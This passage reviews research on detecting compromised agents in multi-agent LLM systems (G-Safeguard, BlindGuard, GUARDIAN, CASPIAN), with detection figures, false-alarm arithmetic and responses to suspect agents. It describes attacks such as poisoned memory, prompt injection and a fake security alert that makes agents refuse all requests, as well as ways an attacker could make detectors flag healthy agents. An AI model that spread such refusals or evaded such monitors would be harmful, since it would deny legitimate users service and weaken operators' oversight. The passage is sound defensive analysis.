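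Better evidence shows that a detector benefits from seeing more of the conversation. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) used a language model to detect attacks on AutoGen systems, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of harmless runs. The model caught 41% of the attacks when it read one turn at a time, 53% when it read the last five turns and 61% when it read the last ten. Reading the whole run raised this to 71%, but that is possible only after the run has ended.

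### Detectors that compare the agents

Several research groups have built detectors that treat the whole system as a graph of agents and messages and look for anomalous agents.

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. After each round, the software converts what every agent has said, and to whom, into lists of numbers. A graph neural network, a model that combines information from linked agents, then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. It also takes in the messages each agent received, so it can use context that a check on one message lacks. The software then cuts the suspected agents' outgoing links before the next round.

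In the tests, attackers spread wrong answers to quiz questions, misused tools or planted false notes in memory. The researchers trained the detector on systems of eight agents and also tested it on larger ones. After three rounds in a system of 65 agents, 51% of the agents were behaving wrongly without the detector and 12% with it.

The detector mainly limits the spread of an attack. In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents answering commonsense questions, 29% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers at the start. Three rounds later, the share was 46% without the detector and 28% with it. In some settings, the detector made things worse. When agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, more of them misbehaved with the detector than without it in all four topologies. In the star topology, the share rose from 17% to 25%.

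Few companies have labelled examples of attacks on their own workflow. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, therefore trained a detector on normal conversations only. To imitate compromised agents, they added random noise to the numbers representing some agents' messages. They scored detectors by the chance of ranking a compromised agent above a healthy one, so 50% is no better than guessing. BlindGuard scored between 60% and 94%, depending on the attack and topology, and G-Safeguard scored between 94% and 100%. But when the researchers trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on poisoned memory, it scored between 60% and 64%, while BlindGuard scored between 73% and 79%. The second comparison is more relevant to a company that does not know which attack to expect.

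Neither result gives much information about false alarms. Every system in the main tests had exactly three compromised agents, and the researchers had each detector flag the three most suspicious agents. In a system with no compromised agents, the same rule would flag three healthy ones.

BlindGuard's score might also point the wrong way once a blocking instruction has spread. The score for agent $i$ among $N$ agents is

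$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}(i,j),$$

where $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity between two agents, so the agent least like the others gets the highest score. Suppose six agents include some blocked ones that all send the same message. The similarity is 1 between two blocked agents, 0.6 between two healthy ones and 0.2 between a blocked and a healthy one. With one blocked agent, its average similarity to the group is 0.33 and a healthy agent's is 0.60, so the detector picks the right one. With three blocked agents, the averages are 0.60 for a blocked agent and 0.47 for a healthy one, and the detector picks an agent that still works. The similarities are made up, and BlindGuard's training might produce different ones, but the detector would have to act before the instruction reached half the system.

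*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) extends the graph over successive rounds. Its model learns from earlier rounds to reconstruct what the agents say and which of them communicate. Before the next round, the software removes the agent whose behaviour the model reconstructs worst. The tests covered mistakes that arise without an attacker, errors planted in one agent and errors planted in messages, mostly in groups of four agents. The detection rate averaged above 80%. On mathematics problems with one corrupted GPT-4o agent, an undefended debate got 45.2% right and GUARDIAN got 72.1%, but DyLAN, an existing framework with no dedicated defence, reached 70.3%.

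An example from the GUARDIAN paper shows the drawback of this rule. Four agents disagreed about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent and then one that was only mistaken, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer. This is a good outcome in a debate, where any agent can supply the answer, but in the invoice system two removals would leave two of the six jobs undone.

These detectors also have an easier task in a debate, because the agents answer the same question and should give similar answers. The invoice company's payment and extraction agents never send similar messages, so an unusual message there is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

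The studies behind the three detectors did not test attacks that block or slow a workflow. An and colleagues came closer by testing G-Safeguard on programming tasks against their own disruption attacks, some of which make agents refuse to work. With G-Safeguard, the attacks' success rate stayed at 96% in AutoGen and rose from 60% to 75% in AgentVerse and from 80% to 93% in MetaGPT. They attribute the poor results mainly to G-Safeguard's design, which assumes that agents have identical roles and take a majority vote at the end. They add that a malicious agent's messages can be indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

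### Following influence while the system runs

CASPIAN checks for changes in how strongly the agents influence one another, so it does not require them to be similar. It records four channels: messages, shared memory, tool calls, and execution data such as response time, token use and errors. For each pair of agents and each channel, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict the other's behaviour, beyond what the other's own history predicts. It needs no examples of attacks and no training on the workflow.

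The estimates for each turn $t$ form a matrix with one row and one column per agent. CASPIAN calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, $\lambda_1(t) \ge \lambda_2(t)$, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

$$g_t = 1 - \frac{\lambda_2(t)}{\lambda_1(t)}.$$

In the harmless runs, the gap stayed wide even when the agents were busy. After an attack began, it shrank by 59% to 85%, depending on the attack type, as influence began to circulate along several paths at once.

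CASPIAN monitors more closely when $\lambda_1$ and the sum $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ both grow while the gap $g_t$ shrinks. It raises the alarm immediately if the pattern has also changed abruptly or spread across channels, and an unbroken path of strong links could carry the attack. Otherwise it waits for a confirmation period of $1/g_t$ turns, rounded up, so a gap of 0.25 gives four turns. It then raises the alarm if the warning signs were present in at least half of those turns and the pattern changed abruptly or spread at least once. It identifies the agent with the most outgoing influence when the warning signs first appeared as the source.

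Venkatesh and colleagues ran 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four frameworks with GPT-5.4. The table gives the results for AutoGen, again with false alarms on 5% of harmless runs.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a filter for single messages | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| GUARDIAN | 63.2% | 49.8% |
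| BlindGuard | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

CASPIAN's lead over the other detectors is large, but some of its figures are inconsistent. In LLM Debate, a framework in which agents argue towards an answer, its detection rate is 84.2% in the comparison with other detectors, but only 72% to 76% for each type of attack measured separately. Its average detection rate across all four frameworks was 79%. The 5% false alarm rate comes from a score for the whole run, while the five-turn figure comes from live alarms, so the table does not show how often a live alarm would be wrong.

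CASPIAN named the right source in 83–86% of successful attacks in AutoGen and about 73% in LLM Debate, taking 1.5 to 2.7 turns on average. If the AutoGen detection and naming rates can be multiplied, it would both catch an attack and name the right agent a little under three-quarters of the time. In roughly one in six of the attacks it caught, a company that removed the named agent would lose a healthy one and keep the compromised one. Its calculations added less than 0.3 seconds to turns that took 13 to 30 seconds.

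Thirty of the scenarios test an attack on availability, in which a false security alert leads agents to refuse all requests and end the session. CASPIAN detected 86% of these attacks in AutoGen, 82% in CrewAI, 75% in MetaGPT and 72% in LLM Debate. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 73% to 98% for AutoGen and 56% to 88% for LLM Debate. These results are the best direct evidence that a detector can identify a spreading refusal, but the scenarios don't include a slow-down attack.

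CASPIAN records response times and token use, which might help against a denial-of-service attack. However, its alarm depends on influence growing and spreading, and an agent that is merely slow might cause neither.

Timing the checks might detect a slow agent better. Suppose a check normally takes one minute on average, with a standard deviation of one minute because some contracts are long. A single check of 90 seconds would not be unusual. But the average of 50 checks has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ minutes, so an average of 90 seconds over 50 checks is about 3.5 standard errors above normal. At one invoice every 3.6 minutes, the company would notice after three hours. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent. A batch of long contracts would look the same as an attack, so the test can show that the agent has slowed down but not that somebody is steering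 it.

### The cost of flagging a healthy agent

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents, one of which is compromised, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy agents. It will flag about ten of the 999 healthy ones. Even if it always catches the compromised agent, the chance that a flagged agent is the compromised one is only

$$\frac{1}{1 + 999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

Detectors look better in tests than in real use because tests contain a larger share of attacks. Attacks made up 77% of CASPIAN's test scenarios. At that share, with its AutoGen detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, about 98% of its alarms would be right. If only one run in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right, and it would raise about 58 false alarms for each attack it caught.

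A small workflow has the same problem if its detector runs often. If the invoice company's detector checks all six agents on each of the day's 400 invoices and wrongly flags an agent in 1% of checks, it produces 24 false flags a day. If the company automatically removes each flagged agent and a person takes 15 minutes to reinstate it, the workflow could be down for up to six hours a day without any attacker, because no agent has a substitute. Reducing this to one false flag a month would require a false alarm rate of about 0.0014%.

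The company could wait for two flags in a row before removing an agent. If the errors were independent, false removals would fall from 24 a day to about one every four days. A detector that flags a compromised agent on 80% of checks would need an average of about three checks, or ten minutes, to produce two flags in a row. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a supplier with unusual contracts could trigger the detector repeatedly.

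There is some evidence that this kind of harm happens in practice. When An and colleagues added G-Safeguard to systems that were not under attack, the share of programming problems solved fell from 58% to 40% in AutoGen, from 60% to 47% in AgentVerse and from 58% to 31% in MetaGPT. A separate filter, trained to recognise prompt injection, reduced MetaGPT's score from 58% to 26%. Cutting off one of MetaGPT's specialised agents can remove a step that no other agent performs.

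An attacker can turn automatic removal against a healthy agent, as with account lockout and circuit breakers, for instance by sending it garbled records that make its replies unusual. The false security alert used to test CASPIAN similarly makes agents stop serving a legitimate user in order to protect the system. Real alerts should therefore use a channel that agents cannot write to, and agents should not act on alerts that arrive as ordinary messages. Venkatesh and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the detector for future work, so nobody knows how easily one could make CASPIAN flag a healthy agent.

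### Removing, restarting or restricting a suspect

Flags are often wrong, so the response to one should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The table compares four responses to a suspected agent that no other agent can replace.

| Response | What it stops | Cost if the agent was healthy | What remains if it was compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Everything it does | Its step stops until somebody reinstates it | Its step is still missing |
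| Cut its outgoing links | Spread to other agents | Its step stops | It can still spend money, and its step is missing |
| Restart it with an empty history | Instructions held in its history | One interrupted task | It may read the same poisoned document again |
| Accept only fixed replies from it | Spread through free text | Details that other agents might need | It can still reject everything or reply late |

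GUARDIAN removes suspected agents, G-Safeguard cuts their outgoing links, and BlindGuard cuts their links in both directions. All three have the same effect on the invoice company's verification agent, whose verdict no longer reaches the orchestrator.

The studies of these detectors did not test restarting, although it greatly reduces the time lost to a false alarm. If each of the 24 false flags led to one repeated check, the company would lose 24 minutes of the verification agent's time a day instead of up to six hours of work. *Breaking Agents* offers limited evidence that some attacks don't outlast the task they occur in. Zhang and colleagues left a successful loop attack in an agent's conversation history, and the agent then carried out ten ordinary instructions normally. CORBA's instruction persists, however, so an operator would have to clear the agent's history and any queued messages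 containing the instruction.

A restart also helps find the cause. If the agent behaves normally afterwards, the cause was probably in its history or in the document it was reading. If it fails again on a different invoice, the cause is more likely to be in a tool, its standing instructions or the model. The company should then replace the faulty component, because another restart won't fix it.

Restricting what agents may pass on makes it unnecessary to identify a suspect. An and colleagues' defence, ACI-Sentinel, uses a model to keep only the parts of each agent's output that bear on the user's request. Against disruption attacks on programming tasks, it cut the attacks' success rate from 80% to 7% in MetaGPT, but only from 96% to 83% in AutoGen, and in AgentVerse the rate rose from 60% to 74%. Without an attack, it lowered the share of problems MetaGPT solved from 58% to 44%. A model that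 filters messages can therefore discard something the next agent needs. Where an agent only has to give a verdict, limiting it to a fixed set of replies would avoid that mistake.

The invoice company could therefore restart an agent at the first flag and accept only fixed replies from it while a person investigates. Automatic removal makes sense for an agent with a working spare, since wrongly removing a verifier would leave the company with one instead of two for a while. Wrongly removing the orchestrator would stop all six agents, so a person should make that decision.
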